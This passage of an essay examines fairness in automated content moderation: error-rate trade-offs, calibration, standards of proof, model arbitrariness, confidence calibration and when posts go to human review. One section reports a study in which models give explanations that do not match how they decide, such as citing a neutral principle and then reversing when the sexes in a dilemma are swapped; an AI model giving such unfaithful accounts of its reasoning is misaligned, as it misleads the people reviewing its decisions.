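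### Why the error rates cannot all match

Multiplying recall by the number of violations gives the number of correct flags. At 80% precision, there is one false positive for every four correct flags. Dividing the false positives by the number of innocent posts gives

false positive rate = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If violations are more common in one group than in another, a moderation system can't have the same precision, recall and false positive rate for both groups unless it produces no false positives or catches no violations.

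Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues, as well as Alexandra Chouldechova, proved versions of this result in the debate over risk scores in criminal justice. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) state it in a general form in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, using two conditions. The first, a form of calibration, is that once we know a post's score, the author's group tells us nothing more about whether the post breaks the rule. The second, a form of equal error rates, is that once we know whether a post breaks the rule, the author's group tells us nothing more about its score. As long as the scores leave some uncertainty, both conditions can hold only if prevalence is the same in both groups.

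Precision compares the false positives with all flagged posts, while the false positive rate compares them with all innocent posts. B has more violations, so more of its posts score high and get flagged, and some of those flags are wrong. It also has fewer innocent posts, so each mistake raises its false positive rate more.

Reich and Vijaykumar also found an exception. If the data are informative enough, calibrated scores can produce equal error rates at one threshold, because only the flags need equal error rates, not the scores. In the example, the platform could combine A's 1,000 top-scored posts with 625 that scored 0.3 and give them all a new score of 0.61. In B, it could keep the 0.8 score for 3,073 posts and group the other 927 with the low-scoring ones. If it then gave the remaining posts in each community their average score, the new scores would be calibrated. A threshold of 0.5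 would give both communities a false positive rate of 0.65% and a recall of 42%.

The platform can equalise both rates only by discarding information. It flags 625 posts that the original scores rate as only 30% likely to break the rule and leaves up 927 rated as 80% likely to. It also makes about 800 more mistakes in total than it would with the original scores, and no other way of equalising both rates in this example would lead to fewer mistakes.

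### The case for one standard

The debate began with COMPAS, a score that American judges use to help decide whether to jail defendants before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants in a Florida county who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of the white ones. But the scores were roughly calibrated. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, found that 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants with a score of seven reoffended.

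Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagines a teacher who grades essays from two classes, and 20% of the Bs she gives in each class go to essays that deserved an A. In one class, 20 essays deserve an A, and the teacher gives ten Bs, two of them wrongly. In the other, only ten deserve an A, and the teacher gives 20 Bs, four of them wrongly. The false positive rate, the share of essays deserving an A that got a B, is 10% in the first class and 40% in the second. A student in the second class who wrongly got a B can complain about the mistake, but has no reason to prefer the first class, where the teacher would have graded the same essay the same way.

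Equalising false positive rates can hurt a disadvantaged group. Long imagines a government that gives money to defendants who are likely to be rearrested. To equalise the rates, the government would have to set a higher threshold for Black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants with the same risk received money.

Using different thresholds for different groups can also do harm. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 Florida defendants to compare rules that each detained 30% of them. Under a single threshold, 32% of the Black defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime were detained, compared with 14% of the white ones. Equalising those rates required a different threshold for each race, which increased violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%. Of the people detained under the separate thresholds, 14% would have been released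 under the single one.

In *Fairness On The Ground*, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), a team at Facebook, reach a similar conclusion about moderation. They argue that if each kind of mistake is equally bad whichever group it affects, the platform should act at the same probability of a violation in every group. This follows from the threshold formula, which includes how bad the two mistakes are but not how common violations are. Equalising false positive rates would usually mean treating the group that posts more abuse more leniently, as though its abuse mattered less.

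They also object that the false positive rate depends on the number of posts nobody would ever flag. If B's members wrote about 296,000 extra birthday greetings, B's false positive rate would fall to 0.20%, the same as A's, even though the system would still flag the same 800 innocent posts.

Equalising the share of violations that the system misses would have a worse side effect. Suppose abusers in B post 5,900 crude insults that the system easily catches, raising recall in B from 54% to 77%. To bring recall back to 54%, the platform would have to leave up 2,700 of the 3,200 less obvious violations it used to catch.

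Even with calibrated scores, a single threshold doesn't guarantee fairness. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant and must detain only people with at least a 30% risk of reoffending. Black and white defendants both reoffend at a rate of 20% overall. The official sorts Black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40% but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. All the scores are calibrated, but the only people detained are the Black defendants scored at 40%. A platform could do something similar by accident if its classifier were good in one language and crude in another. If every post in the second language gets the same low but calibrated score, none is wrongly flagged, but people targeted by abuse in that language get no protection. A single threshold is therefore fair only if the scores are also about as informative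 as the platform can reasonably make them.

### The case for equal risk among the innocent

Long's teacher grades an essay the same way in either class. But a classifier that scores B's dialect as hostile would give a harmless remark from someone in B a higher score than the same remark written by someone in A in A's dialect, so an innocent speaker in B would have good reason to wish to belong to A.

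In *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions*, Di Bello and O'Neil (2020) argue that innocent defendants have a right not to face a higher risk of wrongful conviction than other innocent defendants on comparably serious charges. They discuss the American trial of two brothers of Hmong ancestry, after someone sent a package of opium to their apartment in Minneapolis. An expert told the jury that 95% of local opium smuggling cases involved Hmong people, who were 6% of the population. An appeal court reversed the brothers' convictions. Di Bello and O'Neil argue that such evidence is unfair even if the statistics are correct and the jury reasons perfectly, because it can never be used against innocent defendants from other groups.

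This right protects people from more than needless risks. Suppose guilty people without a college degree are more likely than guilty graduates to reoffend after a mistaken acquittal. Acquitting them then does more harm on average, so adding up the harms could justify a lower standard of proof for defendants without degrees. An innocent defendant without a degree could reasonably object to bearing a greater risk of wrongful conviction just because other people without degrees are more dangerous.

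Taken literally, this right would seem to require equal false positive rates in A and B, at the cost of most of B's protection from abuse. Di Bello and two new co-authors later narrowed it. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, propose that a person's group should not itself cause a higher risk of error. Let C = 1 mean a conviction, Y = 0 innocence, and A = 1 and A = 0 membership of two groups. The requirement is

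P(C = 1 | do[A = 1] and do[Y = 0]) = P(C = 1 | do[A = 0] and do[Y = 0])

The "do" means changing a person's group in a causal model while holding their innocence fixed, rather than comparing the actual members of each group. For moderation, the question is whether an innocent author would have had the same chance of being flagged if they had belonged to the other community.

Suppose 600 of B's 800 false positives come from heated arguments during a bitter local election in a town where many of B's members happen to live. Members of A who lived there would write the same posts and get the same scores. The other 200 occur because the classifier misreads B's dialect, and only those are unfair by the causal test. Without them, B's false positive rate would be 0.64%, still three times A's, but the remaining gap would not be due to membership of B.

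The test can also reveal bias when error rates are equal. Hostile users might report thousands of obviously harmless posts from B, which reviewers clear, while the same reviewers judge B's ambiguous posts too harshly. The easy cases lower B's false positive rate and the harsh judgments raise it, so B's rate could match A's despite the bias.

Sometimes the platform can equalise the risk only by considering group membership. Di Bello and colleagues give the example of innocent Black people who live closer to high-crime areas because of segregation. Witnesses are more likely to see them near crime scenes and mistake them for offenders, so the paper argues that courts should give such sightings less weight. Similarly, if hostile users report B's innocent posts three times as often as A's, a report is weaker evidence against a post from B.

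The causal test may be hard to apply. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, doubt that anyone can say precisely what would happen if a person's race were different. They add that one strict causal definition of fairness often permits only algorithms that make the same decision about everyone. A classifier is easier to test, because researchers can rewrite a remark in another dialect and compare the scores, though the rewritten version may not mean quite the same thing. Di Bello and colleagues developed their principle for trials and leave open whether it applies elsewhere.

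### Who pays when B's members are also the targets

Suppose all of B's rule-breaking posts attack other members of B. Equalising the false positive rates would spare B's speakers 607 wrongful flags but miss 2,429 more attacks on its members. B as a whole would be worse off unless a wrongful flag were at least four times as bad as a missed attack. If the posts attacked members of A instead, B would benefit and A would suffer. A platform therefore needs to know whom the posts attack before it can tell whether equalising the rates helps B.

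Di Bello and O'Neil reply that an innocent defendant still has a complaint even if the group benefits. A lower standard of proof may have made the defendant safer as a citizen, but once on trial, they face only its risks. Di Bello and O'Neil are less sure about police stops. Some philosophers think it is fair to ask innocent people to accept more stops if their own group gains more safety, while other writers doubt that Black Americans would gain overall from racial profiling.

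Sending a post to a reviewer is more like a police stop than a conviction. If B's members suffer most of the abuse, that may justify reviewing more of B's posts, as long as review is quick and the posts stay visible in the meantime. It is a weaker reason for closing accounts in B on less evidence, because closing an account is more like a conviction. Someone who loses years of photographs along with their account may get little comfort from a fall in abuse in the community.

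### The case for thresholds that follow the harm

Supporters of a single standard accept different thresholds when mistakes harm some groups more than others. Bakalar and colleagues give the example of a cancer that is more aggressive in women. Missing a case does more harm to a woman than to a man, so doctors should treat women at a lower probability of illness. Long thinks jail before trial may be worse for Black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher threshold for detaining Black defendants.

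Suppose false positives and false negatives are equally bad in A, which gives a threshold of 0.5. In B, a false positive is six times as bad as in A because members use the platform to find emergency housing and have nowhere else to ask. That raises the threshold to 6/7, or 0.86, and B's posts that scored 0.8 stay up. If missed abuse in B also leads to violence, which makes it three times as bad as in A, the threshold becomes 6/(6 + 3), or 0.67, and the platform flags those posts. Adjusting B's threshold for only one of these differences would be a mistake.

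B's higher prevalence doesn't justify a lower threshold. Calibrated scores already reflect it, so lowering the threshold as well would count it twice.

The harm from one mistake can also depend on how many others there are. Wrongly suspending one member of a support group may have little effect on the others, but if a tenth of the members are suspended, the rest may stop asking for help. Long accepts that a high false positive rate can matter in this indirect way. He also asks which harms should count. A court should probably not be more willing to jail irritating people just because fewer people will miss them, and a platform should not be more willing to silence unpopular people for the same reason.

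Di Bello and O'Neil's reasoning supports raising B's threshold more readily than lowering it. They accept different risks of wrongful conviction when the conviction would harm one defendant more than another, as with more serious charges. They object when the reason is that mistaken acquittals do more harm in one group. By the same reasoning, a platform could require stronger evidence before removing posts from people who would lose more from a wrongful removal, but it could not accept weaker evidence against members of a group because abuse by that group does more damage.

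A platform can avoid much of this conflict by basing the lower threshold on the target of a post instead of its author. If attacks on refugees often lead to violence, the platform can use a lower threshold for posts that seem to attack refugees, whoever writes them. But the lower threshold may still catch more innocent posts by refugees than by other people if refugees write more about their own experiences.

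### One number, two standards

Now suppose B's scores are no longer calibrated. Only 60% of its posts scored 0.8 break the rule, perhaps because labellers misunderstood the dialect. The platform considers a false positive three times as bad as a false negative, so it uses a threshold of 0.75 for everyone. It flags 2,400 violations and 1,600 innocent posts in B. Those false positives do 4,800 units of harm, twice as much as leaving up the violations would have done.

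The platform has set one threshold but applies two standards of proof. It leaves up a post in A that is 60% likely to break the rule but flags a post in B that is equally likely to break it. Long gives the same figures for an imaginary version of COMPAS, where a score of eight means an 80% risk for white defendants and a 60% risk for Black defendants.

All three positions count against this. B's members face a lower standard of proof, innocent members bear extra risk because of their group, and the difference doesn't reflect any difference in harm. If wrongful flags are worse for B's members, the threshold for B should be higher. The error could happen to match a difference that some other harm would justify, but nobody should rely on that.

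The Facebook team measured the standard a system actually applies by having people label posts with scores near the threshold, then estimating the share of violations at the threshold itself. A simple average of the labels would usually be too low, because lower scores are more common, so the team fitted a line that gave more weight to posts closest to the threshold.

Reviewers have thresholds too, although they don't give posts a score. Bakalar and colleagues estimate these thresholds with signal detection theory, a model from psychology. It assumes that each post gives the reviewer a weaker or stronger impression that it breaks the rules, and that the reviewer acts when the impression exceeds a certain strength. It also assumes that the strengths follow two overlapping bell curves, one for innocent posts and one for rule-breaking posts. The researchers can then use the reviewer's error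 rates and the prevalence of violations to calculate how likely a post at the reviewer's threshold is to break the rules.

Suppose reviewers wrongly remove 1% of innocent posts and miss 20% of violations in both communities. Under the model, they start removing posts from A when the probability of a violation is about 20%, but posts from B only when it is about 40%, so they are stricter with A even though the error rates are equal.

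Hiding the author's group from a model doesn't guarantee that everyone faces the same standard. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues built models of diabetes risk from American health survey data, assuming that patients benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5%. A model that ignored race estimated some Asian patients' risk at 1.15% when it was close to 2%. With that model, about 14% of Asian patients would have missed a screening that was likely to help them.

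The researchers also showed that equalising the share of missed cases would mean screening White patients whose risk is above 0.9% and Asian patients whose risk is above 2.5%. Some White patients would be screened unnecessarily, and some Asian patients who needed screening would miss it. This argument against equal error rates is stronger in medicine than in moderation, because the same patient is harmed by both kinds of mistake. In moderation, a speaker may gain from a lenient threshold even when it increases total harm.

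### Judging a post by its author's profile

A platform could make its scores more accurate by using what it knows about the author. Suppose that, judging by its words alone, a post is 40% likely to break a rule, which is odds of two to three. The author belongs to a network of accounts, and membership is three times as common among people who wrote similar posts that break the rule as among people who wrote similar posts that don't. Membership raises the odds to two to one, a probability of 67%. At a threshold of 0.5, the system flags this post but leaves up the same words from someone outside the network.

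If the 67% is accurate, a strict supporter of a single standard has no objection. Di Bello and O'Neil would treat network membership as profile evidence, meaning a trait that correlates with a type of offence but has no particular connection to the offence in question. They would object even though the estimate is correct, because only innocent members of the network bear the extra risk. They concede that this objection may be weaker for traits people choose, such as belonging to a criminal organisation. That concession doesn't cover a first dialect, which nobody chooses, and it may not cover following an account, since people may do that to argue with it.

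Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) question whether a profile is evidence at all. In *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*, they distinguish evidence that someone has committed a burglary from evidence that they committed the burglary in question. In their example, 74% of burglars have a previous conviction for burglary, compared with 1% of the population, so a conviction has a likelihood ratio of 74. But only 40% of those who burgle wealthy areas by day have one, so the ratio for such a burglary is 40. Courts usually don't know the right figure for the particular crime, so Di Bello and colleagues conclude that the profile has no definite value as evidence.

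Their example supports a weaker conclusion, because the lowest likelihood ratio among the kinds of burglary they describe is 40, which is still strong evidence. Not knowing whether the ratio is 40 or 95 makes the evidence imprecise, but it still points towards guilt. The argument is more convincing when the ratio for the particular act could be close to one. For example, the fact that many accounts in a network have posted fraudulent advertisements is almost no evidence that a member's joke about a politician is a threat.

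Courts have to guess whether belonging to a group makes a violation more likely, but platforms can often measure it. A platform can collect posts with similar wording and check whether those from members of a particular network break the rule more often. If they don't, the platform should ignore membership. If they do, membership is evidence, but using it still puts innocent members at extra risk.

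Information about the author can also be specific to the case, unlike a profile based on age or the accounts someone follows. If a man writes "I know where you park" to a councillor, his earlier threats to her help show what he meant, much as a quarrel with the victim can show a motive.

A profile can also help the speaker. When someone uses an old insult for their own group, their membership makes it more likely that the post is a harmless joke. Di Bello and O'Neil think that letting some defendants use a favourable profile is somewhat unfair to innocent people who don't fit it. But allowing it may still be right, because a ban would take protection away from some people without giving more to others. They warn that juries may draw conclusions from a defendant's silence. Similarly, a platform shouldn't assume that someone who hasn't stated their ethnicity is an outsider. If the rule itself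 allows members of a group to use the word, membership is part of what the platform has to establish, not just a clue about the speaker's character.

### Using group membership in practice

In the United States, Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn that race-specific thresholds for detaining people would probably trigger strict scrutiny, the hardest test a court can apply under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. That guarantee restricts governments, so it would not directly stop a private platform from using such thresholds, but a law requiring them could face strict scrutiny. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 generally forbids businesses from treating customers worse because of their race, religion or sex. A separate threshold for one ethnic group could break that law even if the figures on harm supported it.

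The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, bars companies from processing data that reveals ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, except in listed cases. Bakalar and colleagues report that platforms may ask for age and gender but rarely collect or infer race, religion or sexual orientation. Facebook sometimes lacked the data to check whether its systems were fair to particular groups.

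When a platform guesses which group people belong to, wrong guesses can hide the difference in error rates it is looking for. Suppose the system flags 1.6% of innocent posts in a dialect and 0.2% of other innocent posts, and a tenth of innocent posts are in the dialect. A tool for detecting the dialect finds 80% of those posts but also mislabels 10% of the other posts as dialect. The measured rates would be about 0.86% and 0.23%, so an eightfold difference would look less than fourfold. Guessing can also expose people who have good reasons to keep their religion or sexuality private.

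Using group membership to test a system is usually safer than using it to decide about each post. Volunteers can state their own groups and let the platform check a sample of their posts. If the test shows that the system gives too high a score to posts containing a harmless phrase common in group B, the platform can recalibrate the scores of posts that use the phrase harmlessly, whoever writes them. Bakalar and colleagues regard measured unfairness as a symptom and recommend looking for its cause in the data, the labels or the instructions to reviewers. Forcing the groups' numbers to match could hide the cause and increase the total number of mistakes.

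Better data can help B much more than equalising the error rates. Suppose B's 4,000 posts scored 0.8 consist of 3,000 that are 95% likely to break the rule and 1,000 that are 35% likely to, and new training examples let the classifier tell them apart. At a threshold of 0.5, B's false positives fall from 800 to 150 and its false positive rate falls to 0.16%, while recall drops only from 54% to 48%.

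If better data aren't available, the platform can have people review the 4,000 posts before it removes any. If the reviewers judge 90% of them correctly, the platform would wrongly remove 80 posts and remove 2,880 violations. Removing a random selection of the 4,000 to equalise the rates would wrongly remove 193 and catch only 771 violations. If the platform reviewed A's 1,000 top-scored posts in the same way, it would wrongly remove 20 of them. The rate of wrongful removal in B would still be about four times the rate in A, but it would fall from one innocent post in 118 under the original threshold to about one in 1,200.

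## When a score is enough and who must supply more evidence

Under the threshold formula, a platform should remove a post once the probability that it breaks a rule is high enough. Many legal theorists deny that a high probability is enough to prove anything. If they are right, a platform has to do more than compare a score with a threshold before it acts.

### The rodeo and the prison yard

The best-known example is Gatecrasher, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977. In Ross's version, the organisers of a rodeo sue a spectator called John for not paying. They counted 1,000 people in the seats, but only 300 had paid, and nobody received a ticket. John is therefore 70% likely to be a gatecrasher, and a civil lawsuit requires only a probability above 50%. Yet many people feel he should not lose. The organisers could use the same evidence to win against all 1,000 spectators,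 including the 300 who paid.

In the hypothetical case Prisoner, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and nobody can tell which one took no part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, which is well above common estimates of the threshold for "beyond reasonable doubt", but convicting one on that figure alone seems wrong.

A score can be the same kind of evidence. Suppose 100 people post "You won't make it home tonight", 99 of them as a threat and one to tease a friend who is losing at cards. A classifier that uses only those words gives every post a score of 0.99. The score is perfectly calibrated, but the person teasing their friend could object that nothing about the card game affected the decision.

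### What each theory of proof would require

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher think evidence should be sensitive to the truth, so that a court would not have found against John if he had paid. The head count fails this test because it would have been almost the same whether or not he paid. They tie sensitivity to incentives, since the law gives John no reason to buy a ticket if he will lose either way. Ross doubts that such cases are common enough in court to change anyone's behaviour. They may be common enough on a platform, because a classifier repeats the same mistake every day and people notice.

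A system meets this requirement only if it gives the innocent version of a post a lower score. A platform can test that by adding the messages about the card game and checking whether the score falls. A text-only classifier's score will never fall. Ross points out that the requirement is too strict for single decisions, because a wrong verdict can never be sensitive, even after a careful trial with honest but mistaken witnesses. The requirement works better as a test of the system, in which the platform counts how many innocent versions of threatening posts score below the threshold.

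The legal scholar Dale Nance asks instead whether the evidence is reasonably complete, meaning it includes everything a conscientious investigation would find. Under this test, a platform would have to read the surrounding thread before removing the card player's post. If the friend's messages no longer exist, the platform has done what it reasonably could and may act on the score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this account is hard to apply to Prisoner, where there is no further evidence to find.

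Georgi Gardiner argues that proof must rule out every relevant way of being wrong, including some that are improbable. A platform enforcing a rule against threats could list the usual innocent explanations, such as a joke between friends, a song lyric or a target quoting the threat they received, and check each one before removing a post. Deciding what belongs on the list is difficult, because a very long list would leave real threats online. One sensible guide is to include any explanation that has often turned out to be true.

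Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen argue that the side whose version of events best explains the evidence should win. If the message follows an hour of talk about cards and the friend replies with a laughing face, a joke explains the exchange better than a threat does. But the best explanation can still be improbable, so a platform would also need a minimum probability.

### Why probability still matters

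Defenders of probability reply that distrust of statistics may be mere prejudice. Courts convict on the word of a single eyewitness, though witnesses under stress are often wrong. Ross gives the example of an unidentified bus that injures a pedestrian. The Blue Bus Company runs 75% of the buses on the route and the Red Bus Company runs the rest. Tyre marks at the scene match 90% of Blue's buses and 5% of Red's, and a fallen hubcap matches 96% of Blue's and 2% of Red's. If the clues are independent, the odds that the bus was Blue's are 3 × 18 × 48, or about 2,600 to one. Few people would let Blue off, even though all the evidence is statistical.

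Refusing to use statistics also hurts people. Workers who fell ill from asbestos had often handled it for several negligent employers, and nobody could show whose fibres had caused the disease. Courts accepted statistics about exposure as evidence, and Ross thinks they were right, because the workers would otherwise have received no compensation. The target of an abusive post is in a similar position when a platform demands evidence that nobody can supply.

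A high probability seems enough to remove a post once the platform has looked for the evidence it can easily find. Closing an account is a greater loss to the speaker, and a platform can usually find out more about an account than about one message. The platform should therefore check the likely innocent explanations before closing an account, even when the score is very high.

### Rules with several parts

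Cohen also objected that each element of a rule can pass a threshold that the elements together fail, which is the problem that Ofcom's three questions raised. If a post is 0.7 likely to be threatening and, independently, 0.7 likely to be deliberate, the probability of a deliberate threat is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. With a threshold of 0.5, the outcome depends on whether the platform applies the threshold to each element or to both together.

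Common-law courts arguably let a plaintiff win by proving each element separately, which Cohen took as a sign that proof isn't probability. The legal scholar Edward Cheng replies that a court should compare complete stories. If "threatening and deliberate" has a probability of 0.49, "threatening but not deliberate" and "deliberate but not threatening" have 0.21 each, and "neither" has 0.09, the plaintiff wins because the first story is the most probable. The philosopher Rafal Urbaniak objects that the defendant needs only one of the other three stories to be true, and the probabilities of those three add up to 0.51.

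A platform should accept Urbaniak's point, because the post's author has broken no rule in any of those three stories. Removing 100 such posts would silence 51 innocent people. A platform should therefore apply its threshold to the whole violation. If it scores the elements separately, two independent elements need about 0.71 each to reach 0.5 overall, and three need about 0.79 each.

Multiplying the probabilities can also mislead, because the elements are rarely independent. If 90% of threatening posts are deliberate, the probability that the post in the example is both threatening and deliberate is 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. It is simpler to have people label whether posts break the complete rule and calibrate one score against those labels.

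The reverse problem arises when a post might break either of two rules. If it is 40% likely to be a threat and, independently, 40% likely to be hate speech, it is 64% likely to break at least one rule, though neither probability reaches 50%. The formula may support removal, but the platform couldn't honestly tell the author which rule they had broken, so a person should review the post.

### Equally accurate models that flag different posts

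A company may also remove a speaker's post because of chance in how its model was trained. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random numbers that set the order of the examples and part of the classifier's starting state. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published one. On 34% of the test statements, at least two of the 35 disagreed.

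That figure would grow with more versions. Two versions chosen at random disagreed on 8.3% of statements, which is a better measure of luck. When versions disagreed, typically about five differed from the other 30. They sometimes disagreed even on statements that all the human labellers had judged alike. They also disagreed more often about statements attacking LGBTQ people (35%) than about those attacking women or men (30%).

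Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge flipping a coin. The comparison is too harsh, since a coin ignores the evidence and these classifiers mostly agreed. But when they disagree about a post, the person who wrote it still gets no better explanation than that another version would have allowed it. The classifiers were small and predated today's language models, and most of the test sets were deliberately hard. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found large differences among newer systems too, in tests on reclaimed slurs. Systems built for moderation were not reliably better than general-purpose ones, and the errors affected Black users most.

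A platform can use this disagreement by running several versions and sending the posts they disagree about to a human reviewer. That would not catch mistakes the versions share.

### How much a model's confidence is worth

A cheaper method is to ask one model to rate its confidence and have people review only the doubtful posts. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that language models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. If the same happens in moderation, a platform that trusts these ratings will automate too many hard cases and waste reviewers' time on easy ones.

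Part of the problem is that models are more confident in an answer when it is their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six models and found that they assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as if a user had written it reduced the overconfidence. Overconfidence also varied by language in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), where 11% of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin. GPT-4o is an old model, but a platform should still check whether newer models are overconfident in each language it serves.

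When choosing which items to review, the order of a model's confidence ratings matters more than their size. When Hu removed the half of the items each model was least confident about, Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the remaining half fell from 17% to 8%. OLMo-2-7B's fell only from 32% to 25%, because it was often confident when wrong. Hu's correction for overconfidence leaves the items in the same order, so it can't improve the choice of which to review.

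Disagreement between differently instructed copies of a model may be a better signal than one copy's stated confidence. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave five copies of a model different priorities, such as preventing harm, protecting expression and following the law, and used their answers to predict which of 1,000 comments human labellers disagreed about. A single copy's stated confidence was the weakest predictor they tried, with a correlation of 0.26. The correlation was 0.34 for how evenly the five copies split and 0.41 for a measure that also compared their reasons.

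For some comments, the copies produced similar reasons but opposite decisions. They seem to have interpreted the comment the same way but prioritized different values. More evidence won't settle which value should take priority, so someone with authority over the rule has to decide. However, the study predicted disagreement among people rather than model errors, and people can agree on a comment that a model confidently gets wrong.

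### Whether an explanation counts as a reason

A court has to give reasons for its decisions, and a language model can instantly produce reasons for its own. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations reveal how a model decides. One model answered a question and explained its answer. Other models then predicted what it would do in a slightly different case, first without the explanation and then with it. Across 18 models, the explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap between the predictors' accuracy without them and perfect accuracy.

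But 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to do nothing, citing a principle against active intervention. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. A moderation model could similarly cite a neutral rule against "personal attacks" but apply it only to some people's posts. The study covered topics such as health, business and ethics, so the rates for moderation may differ.

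Even an unfaithful explanation can be useful. If a model quotes the words and the rule it says they break, a reviewer can check whether they do. If so, the removal is justified, whatever caused the model's decision. To find out whether the model would treat other people the same way, the platform has to change the speaker or the target and run the post again. It should repeat this test several times, because *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different decisions and explanations for identical input.

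An accurate explanation may still not help the user. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines requests that fail for several independent reasons, where fixing only the stated problem doesn't change the outcome. If a platform removes a post that contains both a slur and someone's home address but mentions only the slur, the user may delete the slur and have the post removed again for the address. The platform should list every reason that would have been enough on its own to remove the post.

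A deeper doubt is whether models follow the written rules at all. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, from standards, such as a ban on reckless driving. A standard leaves more to the judgment of whoever applies it, so people are less sure in advance what they may do. In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) argue that Facebook wrote increasingly detailed rules on hate speech while its AI came to enforce them like a loose standard. They think language models in effect apply a vast number of tiny unwritten rules, which they call "rules by the millions".

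In a result that fits their argument, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave models more or less detailed versions of the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network, and 95% to 96% of each model's decisions stayed the same. The models may have relied on a general sense of what is offensive, or most of the posts may have been easy to judge under any wording. A rule's wording does sometimes matter, as when Hy4 began allowing hatred of immigrants because the definition in its prompt didn't mention them. A platform can test this by changing one clause and checking whether decisions change on the posts it covers.

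If decisions don't follow the written rule, a speaker who shows that a post complied with it may still lose. The speaker then can't meet the burden of production, because they don't know what to prove. The same study found that when two models disagreed about a post, they also tended to cite different parts of the policy. A platform could treat such a mismatch as another reason for human review, and the reviewer should first settle which rule is at issue.

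### Which posts a person should see

Human review is worthwhile when the expected harm from an automatic decision is greater than the burden of the review. Suppose wrongly removing a post and wrongly leaving one up each do 10 units of harm, and the wages and delay of a review count as 1 unit. Let p be the probability that the post breaks the rules. If reviewers never made mistakes, the platform should remove a post automatically when (1 − p) × 10 is less than 1, which means p is above 0.90. It should leave a post up automatically when p × 10 is less than 1, which means p is below 0.10. Posts in between should go to a reviewer.

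Reviewers make mistakes. If they misjudge 10% of posts of either kind, their errors add an average of one unit of loss to each review, and the range of scores that go to review shrinks to between 0.20 and 0.80. The range also shrinks when there are too few reviewers, because posts wait longer. A platform can then rank posts by score and early engagement, as Tonneau and colleagues suggest, so that reviewers see the most urgent ones first.

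The result depends heavily on whose losses the platform counts. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work for the company Zefr, sets the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of an error, which it estimates from lost customers. At that ratio, review would never be worthwhile if both kinds of error were equally serious, since the platform could take the likelier decision and be wrong at most half the time. The paper's formula favours review more than this because it counts the same loss twice, as a charge for each missed error and a credit for each caught one. If including the harm to speakers and targets made an error 20 times as serious, review would be worthwhile whenever the chance of an error was above about 3%.

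Their other proposal, which is more useful, lets the model answer "yes", "no", that the evidence is inconclusive, or that the definition is unclear. When evidence is missing, the post goes to an experienced reviewer, and unclear definitions go to the people who write the rules. They also found that asking the model to reason step by step inflated its confidence, so a longer argument isn't a good reason to skip review.

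### What to look up before acting

Further evidence can be worth gathering even when a score is above the threshold. Take 100 posts that score 0.85, of which 15 are innocent. Suppose reading the thread around each post takes effort equivalent to 0.1 units of harm, and reading them all reveals ten of the innocent posts without clearing any real threats. The platform uses 10 units of effort to prevent 100 units of harm. Nance's demand for complete evidence and the threshold formula both support reading the threads, because evidence that takes little effort to gather and often changes the decision is worth having.

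The evidence a platform needs depends on which rule a post may have broken. For a threat, the platform needs the earlier messages between the two people. For a slur, it needs to know whether the speaker is quoting someone and how people in that conversation use the word. For a suspected scam, it should open the link. A copy of a known massacre video needs less checking, though the clip may be part of a news report. With the costs above, the procedure might be as follows.

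| Probability of a violation | The system has the important context | The system lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | Leave the post up | Leave the post up |
| 0.20 to 0.80 | Send it to a reviewer | Fetch the context and score the post again |
| Above 0.80 | Remove it automatically | Fetch the context first, or use a reviewer if the system can't |

Sometimes only the speaker knows the missing fact. A platform should ask for it before acting when it can check the answer and a delay would do little harm. For example, it could ask an author which book a violent passage comes from. If the post may be a real threat, the platform can hide it first and then ask. A claim that a post was a joke is hard to check, but a speaker who says it was part of a card game can provide the thread as evidence.

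If the speaker doesn't answer, the platform should decide based on the evidence it already has. Many people never see the question, and others may not want to describe a private friendship to a company. Treating silence as an admission would put the burden of persuasion on the speaker.

### Appeals and the burden on the speaker

Most speakers can explain themselves only by appealing after the platform has acted. They must notice the decision, find the appeal form, work out what went wrong and supply evidence, often while the post is losing its audience. The platform usually holds more of the evidence, so it should carry more of the burden of proof. In particular, the reviewer should decide afresh whether the post breaks the rule instead of asking whether the first decision was reasonable.

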